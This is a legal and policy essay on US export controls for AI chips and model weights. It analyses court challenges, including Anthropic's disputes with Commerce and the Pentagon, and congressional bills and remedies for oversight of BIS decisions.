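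Anthropic could have made a similar claim about the June letter, which gave it 90 minutes and no reasons. The government would have answered that the danger was urgent and that Anthropic could object afterwards, which it did, with some success. Legion's claim would have been weaker, because courts are reluctant to give a hearing to everyone indirectly harmed by an order against someone else.

The Malaysian company probably has no due process claim unless it has property or a substantial presence in the United States.

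### Publishing code and publishing weights

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and two academics sued for the right to share it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export his textbook chapter containing encryption code on paper but would need a licence to export it as a file.

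In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It treated source code as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, and it expressly did not rule on compiled code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does when run, which lowers the protection because the government may regulate a program's effects more freely than the ideas in it.

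Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads a page of encryption code to learn how it works. A developer could reply that researchers use other software to study published weights, and that releasing weights is one way the field shares its results. A judge who accepted this argument would probably still allow a narrow ban, such as one on weights that tests had shown to be useful for attacking hospital networks.

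A licensing system for publication would be easier to challenge in court than a ban on one dangerous model. The Bernstein panel objected that officials had no clear standards and that authors who were refused a licence could not go to court. ECRA has the second problem too, because section 4821 exempts licence decisions from ordinary judicial review. That exemption protects BIS in other cases, but might count against it in a challenge to publication licensing.

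### Using a model, from inside and outside the United States

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest precedent for a ban on using a service. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, assuming without deciding that it burdened speech. Because Congress mainly aimed to stop China collecting data on 170 million Americans, not to suppress their speech, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and gave weight to the government's judgement of the risk.

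On that approach, an order to keep the Chinese army off an American model would very probably stand. The June letter is different because Lutnick cut off every foreigner at once, whereas Congress passed the TikTok law after a long inquiry and left the company a way to stay open. Americans also lost access, and they have a right to receive information from others. The Supreme Court recognised that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that held back communist mail from abroad. The government would argue that Anthropic chose to disconnect Americans, though Anthropic could not check nationality in time.

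Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, that a chatbot's replies were protected speech.

Foreigners outside the United States can't make these First Amendment arguments for themselves. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they work closely with American ones. The Singapore firm would need an American customer or partner to sue over its own right to hear from the firm. A foreign student in Boston is better placed, since the First Amendment protects foreigners who live in the United States.

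### How far judges defer

Judges defer more to the government when it invokes national security, but how much depends on what is at stake. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not second-guess the refusal, because predicting who can be trusted with secrets is the executive's job. The case concerned the government's own secrets and staff, so it gives little guidance on controls that affect a private company's foreign customers.

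*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is closer to export controls, because it concerned what Americans may provide to foreigners. American activists wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups on the US terrorist list how to use international law peacefully. The Court ruled against them six to three and accepted the government's view that even peaceful training frees a group's resources for violence. But the majority rejected the government's claim that the case involved only conduct, not speech, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

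BIS would cite *Humanitarian Law Project* to argue that computing power, like the aid in that case, is fungible, so using some chips to train a shopping assistant may free others for a weapons laboratory. A court would probably accept this if officials had explained their reasons, but would be less likely to infer it from a letter that gave none.

### Two courts and one blacklisted company

In 2026, two courts treated the same security claim differently. The Pentagon had demanded the right to put Anthropic's Claude to "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In late February and early March, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

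Anthropic had to bring two cases. Challenges under one of the statutes, section 4713 of title 41, go straight to the D.C. Circuit and can't be heard by an ordinary trial court, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. A company has 60 days from notice to file in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). ECRA gives no comparable route to a company that BIS has singled out.

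On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

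Lin accepted that judges owe deference on security but would not treat security as "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Anthropic still lost its one ultra vires claim, which was against the President's order. It won its statutory arguments against Hegseth under the Administrative Procedure Act, which challengers to BIS can't use.

On 25 September 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

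The rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. Lin applied section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit majority applied section 4713, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. It held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive but held that section 4713 did not require one. National Law Review points out that this reading could cover any software supplier able to push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Henderson thought that Congress had meant sabotage by hostile actors, and that contractors must now accept the Pentagon's terms or could be designated a supply chain risk, according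 to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and the wording of the statutes can't explain why. Both noted that it kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that the dispute was about a contract term, since a government bent on revenge would have walked away. Judge Lin thought it showed the opposite, because officials who really feared sabotage would not have been close to signing a deal. Her finding is most convincing for Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. A disagreement over contract terms might explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why a contractor should stop using it for unrelated work.

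The courts also differed on when Anthropic should get a hearing. Lin held that the company was entitled to one before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit accepted one afterwards because the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

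Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

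The choice of court may therefore matter a great deal. An American developer can usually sue BIS in the developer's home state (California, in Anthropic's case). The Malaysian company would in practice have to sue in Washington, D.C., where *Changji Esquel* binds the trial judges. The September ruling also binds them unless the full court sets it aside.

Section 4821 would not bar a retaliation claim, because such a claim rests on the Constitution. If BIS sent a letter to a developer that had just criticised the government, the developer's lawyers would quote Michael's October vow to use export controls on uncooperative AI companies.

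### Claims, obstacles and prospects

| Claim | Who could bring it | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS gave poor reasons or took no comments first | Nobody, in an ordinary suit | Section 4821 | Almost none |
| The November rule exceeds ECRA | The Malaysian company, among others | It must show a clear breach of a specific prohibition | Poor, though better for chips already abroad than for new shipments |
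| A letter like the June one exceeds ECRA | The developer, or a customer like Legion | The government may withdraw the letter before a judge rules | Fair, if the case lasts long enough |
| BIS gave no notice or hearing | A company with property or a presence in the United States | Courts accept a later hearing if the matter is urgent | Fair for a developer, poor for its customers |
| A ban on publishing weights violates free speech | An American developer or researcher | Weights may count as a tool more than as speech | Uncertain for a narrow ban, better against a licensing system |
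| A ban on using a model violates free speech | The developer and users in the United States | *TikTok v. Garland* | Poor against a targeted ban, fair against one covering every foreigner |
| BIS punished a critic | A company or person in the United States | Proving the motive | Good with evidence like Lin's, but the two courts read that evidence differently |
| The accused needed no licence | Anyone BIS fines or prosecutors charge | The accused must risk the penalty first | Better than suing over the same point in advance |

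## Choosing who should do the weighing: courts, Congress or the executive

Judges have little say over export controls because Congress exempted BIS from most court review, though it could change that. For now, Commerce can also allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The executive therefore decides almost alone how much weight to give Malaysia's interest in the Johor rental.

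### The case for the executive

The best-known argument for this arrangement comes from a case about an export ban. In 1934 Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors then charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to send machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given its lawmaking power to the President.

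The Supreme Court upheld an arms embargo in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Justice George Sutherland wrote that the President alone speaks for the country abroad, has confidential sources and can judge conditions in other countries better than Congress can. Congress may therefore leave him more discretion in foreign affairs than it could at home.

Government lawyers have quoted Sutherland ever since, often to support claims that go beyond what the case decided. Roosevelt had Congress's permission, so the Court did not need to decide what a president may do without it. The Court made that point in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem.

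Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein gave the argument a modern form in *Chevronizing Foreign Relations Law* (2007). They wanted judges to accept the executive's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even where comity or the presumption against extraterritoriality pointed the other way. Those principles exist largely to avoid friction with other countries, and diplomats are better than judges at predicting whether a particular reading will cause it. On this view, a judge in the Johor case would ask only whether BIS's reading of "in-country transfer" is reasonable, and would leave Malaysia's reaction to the State Department.

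Derek Jinks and Neal Katyal replied in the same year that much of foreign relations law exists to restrain the executive, and that it can't do so if the executive interprets it. The Supreme Court has since ended the general deference on which Posner and Sunstein built their proposal. But their argument that the executive makes better predictions is still a reason for Congress to give it wide powers, provided that officials actually consult the diplomats.

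### What Congress can claim

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive statutes since 1949 through which Congress delegated part of that power to the executive for goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress has also taken decisions back, as when it reclassified commercial satellites as arms in the defence bill for 1999 because it was worried about technology reaching China. That moved satellite licensing from Commerce to the State Department.

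Judges usually sort disputes between the two branches with the help of a case from the Korean War. In 1952 President Harry Truman expected a steel strike and ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's mills. The Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, described three situations:

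- The President acts with Congress's permission, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither given nor refused permission. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends on circumstances.
- The President acts against Congress's will. He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

When BIS refuses a licence to ship an H200 to Shanghai, it plainly has Congress's permission. The Johor rental is closer to the twilight zone, since ECRA doesn't mention computing services and only the House has passed the bill that would add remote access. Both sides could claim that Congress supports their position on Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. ECRA allows such letters, but one of the sections he cited comes with a procedure that Commerce apparently skipped.

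Congress is badly placed to make individual decisions. It can't assess thousands of licence applications or respond to a new model within days, and a member whose district has a chip factory may care more about the factory than about Malaysia's interests. Congress is better suited to deciding in general terms how much weight foreign interests deserve, because it votes in public and its laws also bind the next president.

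### What judges could add

Ganesh Sitaraman and Ingrid Wuerth argue in *The Normalization of Foreign Relations Law* (2015) that courts should treat foreign affairs much like any other subject. They found that the Supreme Court had been moving in that direction since the end of the Cold War. Expertise, secrecy and speed matter in foreign affairs, but they also matter in a banking crisis or at a nuclear plant, where judges still review what officials do.

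In *Laker*, the D.C. Circuit objected that judges have no means of ranking one nation's interests above another's. That is a good reason not to ask a judge whether Malaysia's data-centre industry matters more than an American security concern. But a judge can decide, without ranking interests, whether an official had evidence, followed the statute's procedure or considered Malaysia at all. Courts routinely review most federal agencies on these questions, but section 4821 stops them from reviewing BIS in the same way. Sitaraman and Wuerth can be right about those questions even if *Laker* is right that judges shouldn't balance national interests.

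### The executive's record

Commerce imposed the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter three days after Anthropic released its models, faster than any court or committee could have acted.

The letter is much weaker evidence of the executive's expertise. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House in July that no other department had formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global. Officials at State, Defense and Energy normally review applications to export even a single rack of servers, but they had no formal part in an order covering every foreigner. Kessler said the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the job belonged to a centre elsewhere in Commerce that tests AI models.

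That centre's independence is now in doubt. Its staff are informally reporting to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the people who test a model report to the office that wants it restricted, their findings are a weaker check on the restriction.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, according to a Reuters story carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Lutnick apparently repeated the regulation's own test without giving evidence that it was met. He wrote that the requirement would last "until further notice", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

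Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the same method of bypassing the safeguards worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce had not restricted. It also noted that President Trump's executive order on AI had just ruled out mandatory licensing for the most advanced models. The government may have had secret information that answered these objections. But officials can appeal to secrecy whether they have good evidence or none, so secrecy is a poor argument for having nobody check their decisions.

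The idea that the country speaks with one voice abroad is harder to support in the case of chips for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter limits, while Lutnick saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*. Officials said Rubio and Bessent thought the President agreed with the controls they were designing. Months of planning ended after Jensen Huang telephoned the President and recommended selling the H200.

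According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

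The Treasury and the National Security Council, which had lost that argument, wrote the November rule. BIS announced this, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of how divided the agencies were over issuing the rule. The President may give his departments such orders, and the rule was far better reasoned than the June letter. But its authorship is awkward for anyone who defends deference to BIS because of its expertise.

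The rule also came three years after BIS left open the question of renting. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had stopped enforcing the licence requirement on which its checks depended, so chip factories could again supply unchecked middlemen. BIS imposed a new requirement on factories four months later. In these two years the executive acted quickly mainly when it could write to a single company.

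### Three bills on a defence budget

Members of Congress mostly found out about these decisions afterwards. They do have one strong tool, a requirement that Commerce hand over information it has obtained under the EAR if the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks. Warren used it in July, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In November two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, told Lutnick to preserve his records on the H200 sales. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they call the 25 per cent tariff on those chips an apparent tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

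Congress found it harder to legislate. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. In 2026 supporters tried again with three other bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2, the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports them. By mid-July all three were due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office.

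Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House was still opposed in late August. Support in both parties grew after reports in October linked Huang to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset at Megaspeed. On 3 December Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the bills needed, agreed to put them in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The White House has since signalled that it will support some of the measures.

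Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects the President would have to sign it because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

| Bill | What the executive can do now | What it would lose |
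|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | License any AI chip for sale to China, or refuse | The option of licensing the most advanced chips, and of approving H200-class sales without telling Congress first |
| MATCH Act | Exempt allies from its rules on foreign-made chipmaking machines | The option of exempting an ally that won't match American limits |
| Chip Security Act | Decide whether exported AI chips must carry tracking | That decision, since Commerce would have to require tracking or inventory monitoring |

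Negotiators had not published the final text by early December, so the table relies on earlier versions and press reports. Accounts differ, for example, on how long the ban on sales of the most advanced chips would last. Eastland reports at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced, would require Commerce to send two committees a copy of each application at least 30 days before approving it. Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer would not help the Chinese military and that the sale would not leave Americans short of chips, and to act together with the other departments that settle licence disputes. If this had been law in 2026, the committees would have seen the Tencent application before the approval instead of months later, and bypassing Rubio and Bessent with a telephone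 call would have been harder.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, publicly agreed with a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority. Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak because the President's power over these exports comes from Congress.

The redrafted OVERWATCH Act also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Whether it would apply to H100s in Johor depends on the final text. If it did, the Malaysian company could no longer argue that Congress had not authorised the control.

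### How Congress treats allies

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path". But the version introduced in April gave diplomats only 150 days. If an ally that makes chipmaking equipment had not adopted equivalent limits by then, Commerce would have to extend American controls to that ally's machines. Commerce and State could postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps. The items covered included foreign machines with any American content, compared with the usual threshold of 25 per cent.

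A law like this would settle the question of authority, since BIS would be following Congress's orders. A president who kept exempting the Netherlands would then be acting against Congress's will, where presidential power is weakest under Jackson's framework. The objection under international law would remain, though not in an American court.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Dutch members of parliament warned their American counterparts that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported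 that the prime minister would appeal to Congress directly.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed. When European ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, he agreed to keep talking but stressed that it originated in Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. In 2023 the Dutch could settle such matters with the executive, but now they also have to persuade legislators who don't answer for the diplomatic consequences.

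Negotiators softened one provision. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work.

Congress's procedure was not very open either. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had criticised the administration for making policy through private letters. By December congressional leaders were settling the terms of three export laws in private talks, and the public knew of them only through unnamed sources.

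### The courts' record

Judges had almost no part in any of this. Legion's lawsuit over the June letter ended without a ruling, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached opposite conclusions about the same officials. The tariff case shows that courts can settle a clear question of statutory power, but the government had been collecting the tariffs for about a year by the time the Supreme Court ruled. Judges are therefore a realistic check on a lasting rule, such as the November one, but a poor check on an 18-day letter unless Congress gives them a faster procedure.

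### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Speed | Accountability | Information | Regard for allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Slow to write, quick to apply | Anyone can compare a decision with the standard | Officials must say in advance what evidence counts | Good, if the standards require officials to consider allies |
| Time limits on letters | No delay at the start | Officials must justify each renewal | Later decisions can use new facts | Slight |
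| Review by a special court | Adds days or weeks | A judge tests the reasons | Judges can see secret evidence | Depends on whether foreign companies may sue |
| Congressional vetoes over licences | Adds a month or more | Members vote in public | Committees see applications in advance | Slight |
| Agreements with allies | Months or years | Each government answers to its own voters | Allies contribute what they know | Best |

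Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework for advanced models with "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He accepted that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find too dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Such a law could say which tests count, how a developer may respond and which foreign users a restriction may cover. Under such a law, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it was cutting off Danish users.

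Companies design products to fall just below published thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20, and nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do. The law could therefore be strict about evidence and procedure while leaving officials more room to judge what is dangerous. Kessler doubts the value of more rules, telling the House that more regulation does not equate "to more national security". However, a company can prepare for a published rule but not for a letter.

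Time limits would be the easiest change, because BIS already uses them. Its temporary denial orders against suspected offenders last up to 180 days unless it renews them, and its holding code for new technologies generally lasts a year. But time limits alone would have made little difference in recent cases. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and the H20 ban about three months, so a 90-day limit would hardly have affected either. A duty to give reasons within a week would have helped Anthropic more.

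A special court could test those reasons. The obvious model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has approved secret surveillance since 1978, but it usually hears only the government and rarely refuses a request. A court for export letters could do better because the company knows about the letter and can answer it. Congress would have to set a short deadline, since Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. Congress would also have to let foreign companies sue, or the court would protect Anthropic but not the company in Johor.

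Congressional vetoes have the longest record, and it is discouraging. Since the 1970s the executive has had to notify Congress of major arms sales, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop them. According to Khawam, none has blocked a sale. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its vote alone, so each resolution must go to the President, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

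Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before formal notification, when the State Department shows planned sales to committee leaders in confidence and usually waits if one of them objects. This practice depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel despite an objection. Khawam doubts that the same habits would develop for chips under a president who dislikes the arrangement, but still prefers notice and review to a fixed ban, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it.

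A veto over licences also does nothing for a company that Commerce has refused or for customers whom a letter has cut off, because it only lets Congress stop sales that Commerce has approved. If BIS rejected the Malaysian company's application to rent out its H100s, Congress would have nothing to vote on.

Agreements with allies are the only remedy that gives another country a real part in the decision. The Dutch and Japanese arrangements on chipmaking machines show that such agreements can work, though slowly. The main forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus among about 40 countries, including Russia, so new agreements will probably have to involve fewer countries. Malaysia has less to offer than the Netherlands, but it hosts the data centres that Washington worries about and packages and tests a large share of the world's chips. It could offer inspections and reports on who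 rents computing power in return for easier licensing and a promise that Washington will consult it before changing the rules.

Individual decisions should stay with Commerce, since neither judges nor members of Congress could make them fast enough. Congress should decide in advance what evidence Commerce needs and require it to consider the effect on allies, because officials have not reliably done so on their own over the past two years. A court should then check that Commerce met those requirements, but should not rank any country's interests itself. Of the bills now before Congress, OVERWATCH comes closest to this for sales to China. None of the three would require Commerce to give reasons to a developer like Anthropic or to the company in Johor.
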